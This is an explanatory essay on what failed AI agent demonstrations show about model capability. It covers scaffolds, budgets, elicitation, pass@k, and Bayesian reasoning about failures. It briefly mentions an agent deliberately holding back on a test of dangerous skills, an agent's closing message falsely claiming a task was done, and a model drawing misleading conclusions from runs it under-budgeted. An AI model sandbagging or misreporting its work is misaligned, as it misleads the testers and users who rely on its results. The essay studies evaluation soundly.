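# What failed AI agent demonstrations reveal about capability

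## What a failed agent demonstration is and what can cause it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal, such as opening a web page, filling in a form, or writing and running a program. A failed agent demonstration is a public report, such as a news story, a blog post or a video, in which someone gives an agent a task and the agent does not complete it. The cause of the failure determines whether the report is good evidence of what AI cannot do, which is how readers commonly take it. Several of the usual causes have little to do with the model's ability.

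By late 2026 agents can operate most ordinary computer software, as the education consultant Leon Furze observed in *Computer Using AI is Solved* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the management scholar Ethan Mollick rates Anthropic's newest public model as almost equal to human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But agents' abilities are uneven and still have gaps. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

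### The agent, its scaffold and its budget

A language model on its own takes in text or images and returns text. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having no memory across calls and no ability to act. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, supplies both. It consists of the standing instructions (the prompt), the tools, the memory, and the loop that joins them. In each turn of the loop, the scaffold sends the model the task and a record of everything so far. The model returns plain text or a request for a tool, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. The scaffold carries out the click, adds the new state of the screen to the record, and sends the record back. Many developers call the scaffold a harness, which makes it easy to confuse with the evaluation harness, the separate system a tester uses to start, record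 and grade runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that anyone who tests an agent is therefore testing the scaffold and the model together.

The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished, or when the run reaches a limit the tester set in advance on steps, time, money, or tokens. A token budget caps how many tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, an agent may use before the scaffold stops it. Long tasks can use up a budget faster than their length suggests, because the model rereads the record at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record and nothing trims it, the model has read 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens by step n, which is 420,000 after 20 steps and 1.64 million after 40. If the budget counts every rereading, doubling the steps from 20 to 40 uses nearly four times as many tokens. Some scaffolds therefore shorten the record as they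 go, at the risk of dropping something the agent needs later.

### Benchmarks and one-off demonstrations

Researchers usually measure agents with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, often dozens or hundreds, that a program scores. Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a trial, the logic that scores it a grader, and the full record of the attempt a transcript. The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so careful testers run several trials and report how often it succeeds. A one-off demonstration has one task or a few, and a person judges the result by looking at it, though the criteria for success may not have been written down beforehand.

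*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, points out that a benchmark task needs a precise specification and an automatic check, which excludes a good deal of real work. Long tasks also cost too much to run hundreds of times. A single long run avoids both constraints, and researchers who document such runs carefully call them open-world evaluations. But single runs are a poor basis for comparing agents, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. A demonstration in a news story has the same weakness and often lacks the documentation.

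Like journalists, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models, infers limits of capability from field trials. Its *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* cites an agent-run vending machine that made no profit as evidence that AI systems struggle in realistic settings. But it notes that false statements by models may result from training that rewards confident claims, and so need not reveal a limit of capability.

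### One expense claim and seven explanations

In an invented example, a reporter asks an agent to file an expense claim for a train journey through a company's website. The agent has to log in, open a new claim, enter the date, the amount and a spending category, attach the receipt file from the reporter's computer, and press "submit". Half an hour later the reporter looks in the company's system, finds no claim, and writes a story headlined "AI cannot file expenses". Agents already do this job, and *How AI Agents Are Automating Expense Reports and Saving Travelers Time* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes their use in mid-sized firms. But the reporter's agent failed, and the reason could be any of the following.

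The reporter may have used an old or cheap model. Developers sell several models at once, at very different prices, and a free account may give access only to a weaker one. A story can also appear months after the test, when better models are on sale. In these cases the failure is real, but it is evidence only about the model tested.

The agent may instead have failed because it lacked a tool. Suppose the scaffold lets it click and type but not attach a file. The form rejects any claim without a receipt, so a more capable model would get stuck at the same point. METR (2024), an organisation that tests how far AI models can act on their own, lists similar faults in its guidelines for testers: tools that do not work, a prompt that describes the tools wrongly, and a bug that cuts off part of the task instructions. An agent can also fail because it lacks a fact. Without access to the current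 date, for example, it may put the wrong year on the claim.

The agent may have failed because the company's login page had a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. Kapoor and colleagues treat such obstacles as incidental to the ability being tested, and in their own experiment they told the agent it could hand CAPTCHAs to a person. But a firm that wants its claims filed overnight, with nobody at the keyboard, has reason to consider the login page part of the task.

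A demonstration can fail because the agent runs out of tokens. An agent might log in, fill in every field of a form, attach the receipt, and reach its token limit one click before the end. An agent that checks each entry is more likely to fail this way than a hasty one, because checking uses tokens. Even a strong model can misread such a failure. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out on other models. Astra set their token budget so low that some runs returned no answer, then treated the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

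An agent can also stop early with plenty of budget left. METR's list includes agents that do part of a task and suggest that somebody else finish it, agents that wait for a confirmation nobody will send, and agents that mistake a hard task for an error in the instructions. In the expense case, the agent might complete the form and then ask whether to submit it while the reporter is away. The developer may well have trained the model to ask, which makes sense in a product that handles money but can cause the agent to fail a test.

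The scoring may be at fault. The agent may have filed the claim in the company's system under "rail" while the reporter searched under "travel". A benchmark's grader makes the same kind of error when it accepts only one answer though the instructions allowed several. Scoring can also err in the agent's favour. If the agent's closing message says it has filed the claim when no claim exists, a reporter who trusts the message will record a success. For this reason, Anthropic distinguishes the closing message from the outcome, which is the actual state of the system at the end. Repeating the task exposes some of these faults. According to Anthropic, when a leading model scores zero over many trials, the task is most often broken, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise advises testers to suspect the task or the grader before the model. A reporter who runs the task once cannot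 make that check, because a single trial can only yield zero or one hundred per cent.

Finally, the model may be unable to do the work. Suppose the ticket also covers a private detour, and the company's rules require the employee to deduct that part of the fare. The model gets the deduction wrong on every attempt, even though it has all the tools it needs and budget left over. METR calls a failure like this "real" and contrasts it with spurious failures, which have an easy, general fix and are weak evidence about the model's underlying ability. The distinction is uncertain. METR counts a failure as real when nobody sees an obvious fix, but it allows that better scaffolding might cure some of these failures, and it describes its scheme as informed guesswork from experience. It also allows that a fix for one task may cause trouble on another. For example, telling the agent to check less would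 save tokens on a simple form but let errors through on a complicated one.

A failure can also have several causes. An agent without an upload tool may spend its whole budget looking for a workaround. If the CAPTCHA were removed, the agent might still get the fare calculation wrong. So finding a spurious cause does not show whether the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

The headline "AI cannot file expenses" fits all seven explanations, because the reporter has the same evidence in each case, a search that found no claim. The headline also generalizes from one model to "AI", from one afternoon's conditions to "cannot", and from one company's website to expenses in general. To tell the explanations apart, the reporter would have to look at the set-up and read the transcript. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that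 professional evaluators need to do this too, because a pass or fail result leaves out the actions and reasoning that led to it.

### Latent capability and the elicitation gap

If the agent without an upload tool could have filed the claim with one, its model had a latent capability, which is something a model could do under good conditions, whether or not anyone has yet shown it. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: writing prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break the task into parts, giving it a command line or internet access, generating several answers and keeping the best, building a better scaffold, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. METR adds modest amounts of further training to these techniques.

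The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test recorded and the highest score the same model could reach with better elicitation. Testers know only the best score anyone has obtained so far, so a measured gap is a minimum. If the expense agent files 3 claims out of 10, and 8 out of 10 once someone adds the upload tool, the gap is at least 50 percentage points (leaving chance aside), and further improvements to the scaffold may show that it is larger.

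Safety testers care about the gap because other people can close it later. Under METR's guidelines, testers try to score the abilities that a plausible amount of further work would bring out, because users, or people who steal the model, might do that work themselves. A companion METR report justifies adding a safety margin to test results on the same grounds. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, refers to numerous past cases in which a model's latent capabilities were discovered, sometimes long after its release.

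Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes capabilities (a model's skills) from propensities (what it tends to do), and defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on the score particular models will achieve. Failed demonstrations rarely yield such a bound. An agent that succeeds without a shortcut or outside help has at least that much ability, but a failure sets an upper bound only if the tester tried so hard that nobody else is likely to do much better. A reporter who tests an agent for one afternoon with one account can hardly meet that condition.

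Human help counts as elicitation only up to a point. If a person solves the CAPTCHA, the agent has still filed the claim, but if the person also works out the deduction, the agent has only done the typing. Kapoor and colleagues concede that human help makes it hard to say where the agent's performance ends, and they ask evaluators to document when, why and how anyone stepped in. A figure for the elicitation gap therefore means little unless evaluators also report what help the agent received.

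Reports of failed demonstrations can understate what models can do, and whether that matters depends on what the reader needs to know. A firm deciding whether to let an agent handle its expense claims needs to know the agent's typical performance, meaning how well it does under ordinary conditions, including obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. If the firm's fraud team is worried that someone might use agents to file thousands of false claims, it needs to know their maximum performance, which is how well they do under the best conditions an attacker could arrange.

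## Maximum performance and typical performance

Work psychologists have long distinguished what people can do from what they usually do, mainly to help employers choose staff. An applicant who does well in a one-hour test may work slowly once hired, so an employer who relies on the test may expect too much. News stories about failed agent demonstrations can lead to the opposite mistake, because readers see an agent's typical performance and may underestimate what it can do at its best.

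### The distinction in work psychology

In 1949 the American psychologist Lee Cronbach divided the tests employers give applicants into two kinds, as Klehe and Latham (2008) recount in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*. Tests of maximum performance, such as those of reasoning or a particular skill, encourage candidates to earn the best score they can. Tests of typical performance investigate, in Cronbach's words, "not what the person can do but what he does". One of his examples was courtesy, where the employer needs to know whether an employee stays polite in her daily work.

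In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli extended the distinction between maximum and typical performance from tests to jobs. They set three conditions for a measure of maximum performance: the workers know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to try as hard as they can, and the measurement is short enough for them to stay focused throughout. Typical performance is a worker's average output over a long period, when the worker has no special instruction and little awareness of being watched.

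*Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007) sets out the simple theory behind these conditions. Performance depends on ability and motivation, and motivation consists of three choices: whether to work on the task at all, how hard to work, and whether to keep going. A worker under observation has little choice but to work on the task. The instruction raises effort, and the short duration means that persistence hardly matters. If everyone's motivation is high, the remaining differences between people should mostly reflect ability. Sackett and his co-authors treated maximum and typical performance as ends of a continuum, so a measurement is closer to one end only relative to other measurements.

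Their evidence came from supermarket cashiers, in two samples of 635 and 735 people from 12 chains. For typical performance, they used the average number of items a cashier scanned and the number of entries she cancelled per shift. For maximum performance, they recorded the cashiers' speed and accuracy over several short timed periods. The two measures were only slightly correlated, so a cashier who was fast in the timed trial was not necessarily fast on a normal shift. Cascio and Aguinis (2001) note the weak correlation in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, a review of American hiring rules.

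A later meta-analysis, from 2012, found a stronger but still moderate relationship between maximum and typical performance. The corrected correlation was .42, which means the two measures share about 18% of their variation. Task complexity and study setting affected the correlation, but the timing features the researchers examined made little difference.

Klehe and Anderson tested the theory by asking 138 students to look up hardware prices on two retailers' websites for an hour and a half. Each student worked alone in a room, on a computer with games and open internet access. After about 45 minutes the experimenter came in, watched for five minutes and left. The students entered 0.87 correct prices a minute while the experimenter watched, compared with 0.65 before and 0.70 afterwards. They spent 82% of the time on the task while observed, compared with 70% and 59% when alone. Scores on a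 knowledge test correlated at .50 with performance under observation and at .33 and .25 without it, which fits the claim that maximum performance depends more on ability than typical performance does.

One result fits less well, because the students worked harder under observation but searched less efficiently than in the final period, jumping about more between products and retailers. So even people do not necessarily use their best method under the conditions that make them work hardest.

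Klehe and Latham studied teamwork in a real setting, a Canadian business course in which 167 students were rated by their classmates. Ability and motivation both predicted typical performance, while only ability predicted maximum performance. But they also note that the evidence is thin. Many field studies compared a maximum measure of one thing with a typical measure of another, or took the two measures at different times, and laboratory studies cannot observe anyone over months. Sackett concluded in 2007 that little research had properly addressed how closely maximum and typical performance are related. The distinction is well founded, but the figure of .42 is not a sound estimate for machines.

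Cascio and Aguinis point out that hiring tests usually measure applicants' maximum performance, while supervisors judge employees on their typical performance. They suggest that this mismatch partly explains why hiring procedures seldom account for more than a quarter of the variation in job performance.

### Three conditions, applied to an agent

People who know they are being tested work harder because they have something to lose. An agent has no job to lose, so testers have no general reason to expect it to do better when it can tell it is being tested. It could even do worse, if it recognised a test of dangerous skills and held back.

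The instruction to try hard carries over more easily. The tester writes it into the prompt and can check in the transcript whether the agent followed it. The expense agent that fills in the form and then waits for permission to submit it has, in effect, not followed the instruction to finish the job. Effort is also partly a setting, since developers and users can often choose how much a model reasons before it acts. A reporter may leave that setting low without knowing it exists.

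The condition on duration has to be reversed for agents. A short test suits people because they tire and get bored. In Klehe and Anderson's experiment, the students made 9.5 relevant clicks a minute in the first period alone and only 7.9 in the last, and eight volunteers left, complaining that the task was too strenuous or too boring. Agents do not get bored, although a long record of earlier steps can cause other problems. They need enough tokens to finish the task and check the result, so the equivalent condition is a token budget large enough that increasing it would not help, though nobody knows beforehand how large that is.

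More fundamentally, a cashier's maximum performance is easier to measure than a model's. Once she is trying her hardest at her usual till, her employer has little left to vary, so a few timed trials come close to her maximum. A model's performance also depends on the scaffold, tools and budget it is run with. Five scaffolds, four sets of tools and three budgets give 60 combinations, and developers keep writing new scaffolds. No one ever observes the model's maximum, so a measured elicitation gap is only a lower bound on the true gap.

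This weakens the inference that made the three conditions useful. When everyone is highly motivated, an employer can attribute the remaining differences in performance to ability. Giving every model the same scaffold doesn't justify the same conclusion, because a scaffold may suit one model and hamper another. A tester who wants to compare maximum performance may have to tune the scaffold separately for each model, but the comparison then partly measures how well the tester tuned it.

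A claim about an agent's typical performance also has to specify which users it covers, because a firm with its own software engineers typically gets different results from someone with a free account. If a reporter tests the agent on a free account with its default settings, the result may be a fair sample of what free users get but a poor guide to what the firm would get.

Testers can at least measure how much particular obstacles matter. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, proposes doing this one step at a time. The tester measures the model's success rate on a given step when it works from its own earlier results (natural capability), when it is given correct earlier results (intrinsic capability), and when it is given false ones (resilience capability).

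Suppose the expense agent has to read the fare from a scanned ticket and then deduct the private part of the journey. It reads the fare correctly half the time. It gets the deduction right 90% of the time when it has the right fare, and never when it has the wrong one. Its natural capability at the deduction is therefore 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, but its intrinsic capability is 90%. Most of the wrong deductions come from misreading the ticket. The method keeps a tester from blaming the arithmetic for those failures, but it does not find the model's maximum, since a better prompt might raise the 90% too.

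### Success at least once and success every time

Repeated attempts bring the two kinds of performance into view in another way. Researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

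- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

The same agent can look almost perfect on pass@k and almost useless on pass^k. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on every task and makes five independent attempts at each, the chance that all five fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so pass@5 is about 99%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, so pass^5 is about 8%.

An agent that always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest also has an average score of 60%. Its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60% too, because each task gives the same result on every attempt. Most real agents probably fall between these extremes, like the one in the middle row of the table.

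| Chance of success on each task | Average score | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 90% on half the tasks, 30% on the other half | 60% | 92% | 30% |
| 100% on 60% of tasks, 0% on the others | 60% | 60% | 60% |

These agents have the same average score, but running every task twice would largely distinguish them. Over 100 tasks, the agent in the top row would pass about 36 both times, while the agent in the bottom row would pass 60.

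Which measure matters depends on the use. Someone sending false expense claims may need only one in five to get through, so pass@5 is the better measure of the threat. For a firm that wants its own claims filed correctly every week, pass^5 is more relevant, and published reliability data on current agents often concern this kind of consistency. But pass@k is useful only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt. A programmer can run five versions of a program against tests and keep the one that works, but an expense agent that files a claim five times may leave the accounts department with four wrong claims to find and delete.

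The formulas also assume that attempts are independent, and often they are not. Repeating a task reduces the effect of chance but not of a fault in the set-up. If the scaffold has no upload tool, for example, the agent fails on the fifth attempt for the same reason as on the first, so a pass@5 of zero gives no more information about the model than a single failure did.

Pass@k corresponds only roughly to maximum performance, and pass^k only roughly to typical performance. Sackett later described maximum performance as the level a person can produce on demand when trying hard. He could make seven out of ten basketball free throws if he concentrated, and an occasional run of ten would be luck. By that standard, an agent that succeeds once in five attempts has not shown that it can do the task on demand. Its maximum performance is the highest single-attempt success rate it can reach under good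 conditions.

A scaffold can bring typical performance closer to maximum performance by making repeated attempts itself. If it generates five answers, checks them and returns the best one, the user sees only one attempt. When the checks are reliable, the single-attempt success rate with the scaffold approaches the pass@5 of the system without it.

Almost any model can score well on pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, if k is large enough. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500. A program that guesses at random on multiple-choice questions with four options has a pass@10 of 94%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sets two thresholds for the probability of success at a given computing budget. Tasks below the lower threshold, which is tiny, count as out of the model's reach. Tasks above the upper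 threshold, which is much higher, count as ones the model can do reliably. The tasks in between are the frontier, where results vary from run to run. The choice of upper threshold depends on who is using the results, and a fraud investigator, for example, would set it lower than an accountant.

### What it means for a model to be able

Disputes over failed demonstrations are partly about the word "can". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on philosophers' work on human abilities to define it. They call their definition a conditional analysis of model abilities. Roughly, a model has a capability if "trying" to do the task would reliably lead it to succeed. They put "trying" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent with intentions.

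Because the definition is conditional, a failure need not count against an ability. Someone who can swim does not lose the ability while sitting on the beach. Similarly, when an expense agent stops to ask for permission, this does not show that it was unable to press the button. The word "reliably" matters as much in the definition as "tried" because it rules out lucky guesses.

Harding and Sharadin also distinguish general abilities, such as filing expense claims, from specific ones, such as filing a particular expense claim this afternoon. A demonstration settles whether the agent the reporter ran had the specific ability, but the headline is about the general one. To test the general ability, a tester has to choose tasks and a standard of success that together represent it. In their example, a man says he can spot forged Ming vases, and testing him on vases from another dynasty is informative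 about that skill only if the two kinds are similar enough.

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. They count everything else, including the scaffold and the hidden instructions that a company adds to its product, as background conditions. On this view, the model may be able to file the claim even though the agent built on it cannot. They also set aside statements about what people can do with a model's help. For example, a beginner might be able to write malicious software using a model that could not write it alone.

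Linguists draw a related distinction between competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, which is what the speaker produces, including slips and the effects of limited memory. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, applied this distinction to models that are now old. They compared two ways of testing whether a model has learned a rule of grammar. One was to read the probabilities the model gives to different words. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned the rule should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The other was to ask the model in words what is most likely to come next.

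Across four experiments with six models, measuring probabilities generally worked as well as asking the model questions, or better. The two methods also agreed less as the question moved further from simple word prediction. A question in words tests both whether the model has learned the rule and whether it can answer questions about the sentence. Hu and Levy therefore conclude that failing to answer such questions does not conclusively show that the model lacks the knowledge. Measuring probabilities is less useful to reporters today because many companies do not release them.

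Comparisons between people and machines have the same problem. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that a gap in performance shows a gap in competence only if both sides face comparable constraints. Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, later found a clear case of unequal constraints in earlier work, which had concluded that language models handle nested sentences, in which one clause sits inside another, less reliably than people do. The people had received instructions and practice, and the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, with much less content than the human training, they did better than the people had.

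Such results invite the objection that counting a model as able to do whatever it could do under some prompt sets too low a standard for ability. Almost any model will give the correct deduction if the prompt contains it, and no one would say that this shows an ability to work it out. Under that standard, every failure could be excused by claiming that some prompt nobody has written yet would have worked.

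One answer is to require success across many prompts. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when the model's average performance over a range of similar questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items, and treats one failed item as an observation that still needs a diagnosis.

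Averaging over prompts can hide a capability, however. Suppose that nine ordinary prompts fail every time and one carefully built prompt succeeds every time. The average success rate is 10%, which suggests that the model can't do the task, but anyone who has the tenth prompt, including a fraudster, has a working tool. *The Master Key Hypothesis* allows for this by calling a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training to acquire it. But METR counts modest amounts of further training as elicitation, so the two approaches would give different answers about a skill that appeared after a little training.

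The better answer to the objection is to judge a prompt as we would judge human help, by how much of the task it does. Telling the model to check its work leaves the task to the model. A detailed list of steps for one company's website is a harder case, because the list may do part of the task itself. Saying how often the model succeeded, and under what conditions, is therefore more informative than saying only that it "can" or "cannot" do the task.

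### Measuring propensities separately

An agent can have the skill and tools for a job and still fail because of how it tends to behave. It may guess when it should look something up, or ask when it should act. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring such propensities separately from capabilities and using both to predict success.

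The analysis starts from item response theory, a standard model from educational testing. The model gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a correct answer at σ(a(θ − b)). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a controls how steep it is. The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and more ability always raises it.

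Propensities do not work like that, because too much can be as bad as too little. An expense agent with no caution submits wrong claims, and one with too much never submits anything. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task an "ideal band" with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two curves together:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

In this formula, θ is the strength of the propensity. The first curve lowers the probability when θ is too low, and the second lowers it when θ is too high. The factor A makes the probability reach 1 in the middle of the band. The curves are steeper when the band is narrow, which keeps the probability near 50% at each limit. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary one for ability.

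In one example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless model picks the 1% chance of $500, and a timid one takes the $10. On a scale where positive numbers mean risk aversion, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. With the basic slope set to 1, a model at −1 is certain to choose correctly. The probability falls to about 54% at 1 and to 4% at 3, even though the arithmetic is no harder for a timid model.

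The researchers wrote tests for four propensities: avoiding risk, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They kept the questions easy so that ability would hardly matter. Then they gave twelve models instructions to raise or lower each propensity in steps. Most models changed as instructed, with a correlation of 0.9 or more between the instructed and the measured level, but a few barely responded. Without instructions, the models differed a good deal. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on avoiding risk, close to the reckless edge of the band in the example, while several others leaned towards caution.

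The researchers tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They trained one predictor on 18 kinds of ability that each question demands, and another on those plus the propensities. They compared the two by the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is random guessing. On six existing benchmarks, adding the propensities raised this figure by 0.019 when the benchmark being tested was left out of training, and ten of the twelve models showed a gain. When the training data included questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, too small to distinguish from chance.

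An improvement of 0.019 means about two more correct rankings in every hundred, so predictive power is not yet a strong reason to measure propensities. But the benchmarks may understate how much propensities matter, because they consist of questions with fixed answers, where a model has few chances to give up early, ask for help or take a needless risk. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks, and leave that to future work.

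Their approach differs from the older psychology in focusing on propensities rather than motivation. In Sackett's account, motivation separates typical from maximum performance, and more of it should help. Neither more nor less of a propensity is always better, which may help explain why a fix that makes an agent succeed at one task can cause trouble on another.

In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues released a larger set of tests, described in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), with 8,376 questions covering 28 propensities, from impatience and conscientiousness to the need for power. One language model wrote the questions to fit chosen bands, and another judged the bands without seeing the intended answers. The second model matched both limits of the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2%. Agreement was much lower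 for some propensities, such as universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone), where the model came within one level for only 54.4% of the questions.

These figures show that two language models read the same definitions in broadly similar ways, but not that the questions measure what they are meant to measure. Romero and colleagues say that no independent standard exists for the right band, and they have not used the battery to estimate the propensities of any AI system. A tester who suspects that an agent failed because it was too cautious still has to find the evidence in the transcript.

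## How much one failure should change an estimate of ability

A failed demonstration is some evidence that a model lacks an ability. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a model with the ability would fail the same test. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, provides a way to calculate it.

### One failure in a good test and in a weak one

Suppose a reader has no idea whether a model can file expense claims and puts the probability at 50%. Assume for simplicity that a model without this ability always fails, while an able model succeeds 90% of the time in a good test, with the right tools and a generous budget. If 200 models each take the test once and 100 of them are able, 10 of the able models fail, and so do all 100 of the others. Able models account for 10 of the 110 failures, so one failure lowers the probability that a model is able from 50% to about 9%.

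In a weak test, an able model succeeds only 30% of the time, perhaps because the agent often runs out of tokens. If 100 able models and 100 unable ones take this test, 70 of the able models fail along with all the unable ones. The probability that a failed model is able is then 70/170, or 41%, so one failure lowers an initial estimate of 50% only slightly.

Bayes' rule gives the same results without the imaginary models. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the model is able divided by the probability that it is not:

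odds after the failure = odds before × P(failure if able) / P(failure if unable)

Statisticians call the last fraction the likelihood ratio. It is 0.1 in the good test and 0.7 in the weak one. A ratio of 1 means that able and unable models are equally likely to fail, so the failure gives no information about ability.

The answer also depends on the reader's estimate before the failure. A reader who knows that several similar models already file claims might start at 90%. After one failure, that estimate falls to 47% if the test was good, but only to 86% if it was weak. So two people can read the same story, reason correctly and still disagree. For most news stories, both the starting estimate and the success rate of an able model are guesses. But anyone who concludes from one failure that the model can't do the task has in effect assumed that an able model would hardly ever fail that test.

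### Why ten failures may add little to one

If a reporter runs the weak test ten times and the agent fails every time, the evidence against the model is much stronger, provided the runs are independent. An able model would fail all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, which leaves about a 3% chance that the model is able.

But the 30% success rate could be partly due to a faulty set-up. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the set-up is broken for every run, for example because the scaffold has no upload tool. If the set-up works, an able model succeeds on 60% of runs. Its chance of success on a single run is still 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, so one failure still leaves a 41% chance that the model is able. But the chance that an able model fails all ten runs is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4¹⁰, or just over 50%, so ten failures leave a 33% chance that the model is able.

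| Failures in a row | Chance the model is able, if runs are independent | Chance the model is able, if the set-up may be broken for every run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 33% | 37% |
| 5 | 14% | 34% |
| 10 | 3% | 33% |

In the right-hand column, a thousand more failures would not bring the probability below 33%, so checking the set-up would tell the reporter more. If the upload tool is missing, the ten failures are not evidence about ability and the probability returns to 50%. If the set-up is sound, the same ten failures reduce it to about 0.01%. One way to check is to give the agent a much easier task that needs the same tools, such as a claim for a single bus fare. METR's guidelines treat a low success rate on easy tasks as a sign that the testers have not brought out the agent's full ability.

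A model's settings can also make it fail on every run. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt gives the same answer. According to a comment under the 2020 forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a model can fail on every run this way even though it would succeed nearly every time with a different setting and some ranking of its answers. The comment attributes some widely shared examples of failure to this problem.

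The common cause can also lie in the model itself. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces have to swap places along a line. They gave models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models almost never made mistakes on most moves, but on a few hard ones they were consistently wrong more than half the time. Taking a majority vote over many answers did not help. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a majority vote over eleven answers is right only about 25% of the time.

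These failures are evidence of a real weakness, since the set-up worked on all the other moves. But the hard moves mostly differed from model to model, so the failures are better evidence about a particular model than about AI in general.

### Why a success usually counts for more

In August 2020, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a critique of what was then OpenAI's newest language model, in MIT Technology Review. In one example, a thirsty person with a cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Their *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* gives the results of 157 such tests. All but nine were run at two settings, one with a temperature above zero, so a fixed temperature of zero cannot explain most of the failures.

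Enthusiasts for GPT-3 answered lists of this kind by arguing that sampling a model's output can prove that knowledge is present but not that it is absent. In the blog post *GPT-3* (2020), Arram Sabeti wrote that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work. A common comparison was with intelligence tests, on which hardly anyone gets a top score by accident, but a child who is bored or dislikes the examiner can easily get a low one. There was some evidence for this view. GPT-3 had scored below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but better prompts later raised its score above 70%.

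Bayes' rule explains why a success on a weak test can change an estimate of ability more than a failure does. Suppose that an able model passes the test 30% of the time and an unable one passes 1% of the time by luck. A success multiplies the odds that the model is able by 0.30/0.01, or 30. A failure multiplies them by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. The less often able models pass, the less a failure matters, but a success remains strong evidence as long as unable models pass much less often than able ones.

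Marcus and Davis had anticipated the reply. They showed that GPT-3 gave the right answer about the juice when they turned the story into a question with two options, "dangerous" and "safe", but they objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That objection is decisive for anyone who wants to rely on the answers, because a user who does not already know the answer cannot tell a good prompt from a bad one. It is less persuasive as support for their larger claim that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge.

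Their example also shows a weakness in the slogan. A model that knows nothing about juice will pick the right option half the time. If an able model would be right 90% of the time, one correct answer raises the probability that the model is able from 50% to only 64%. The new wording given to GPT-3 also specified that some of the mixtures were harmless, which the original story did not.

A success is strong evidence of ability only if a model without that ability would rarely have produced it. Such a model may succeed by luck, because the answer was in its training data, or because a person did the hard part. METR advises testers to look for signs of memorisation, such as long word-for-word quotations from a known solution, or a complete working program written in one go when they would expect it to take several rounds of testing.

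Some failures are strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, even though an untried prompt might work. If the model fails two good tests that have no likely fault in common, the probability that it can do the task falls from 50% to about 1%.

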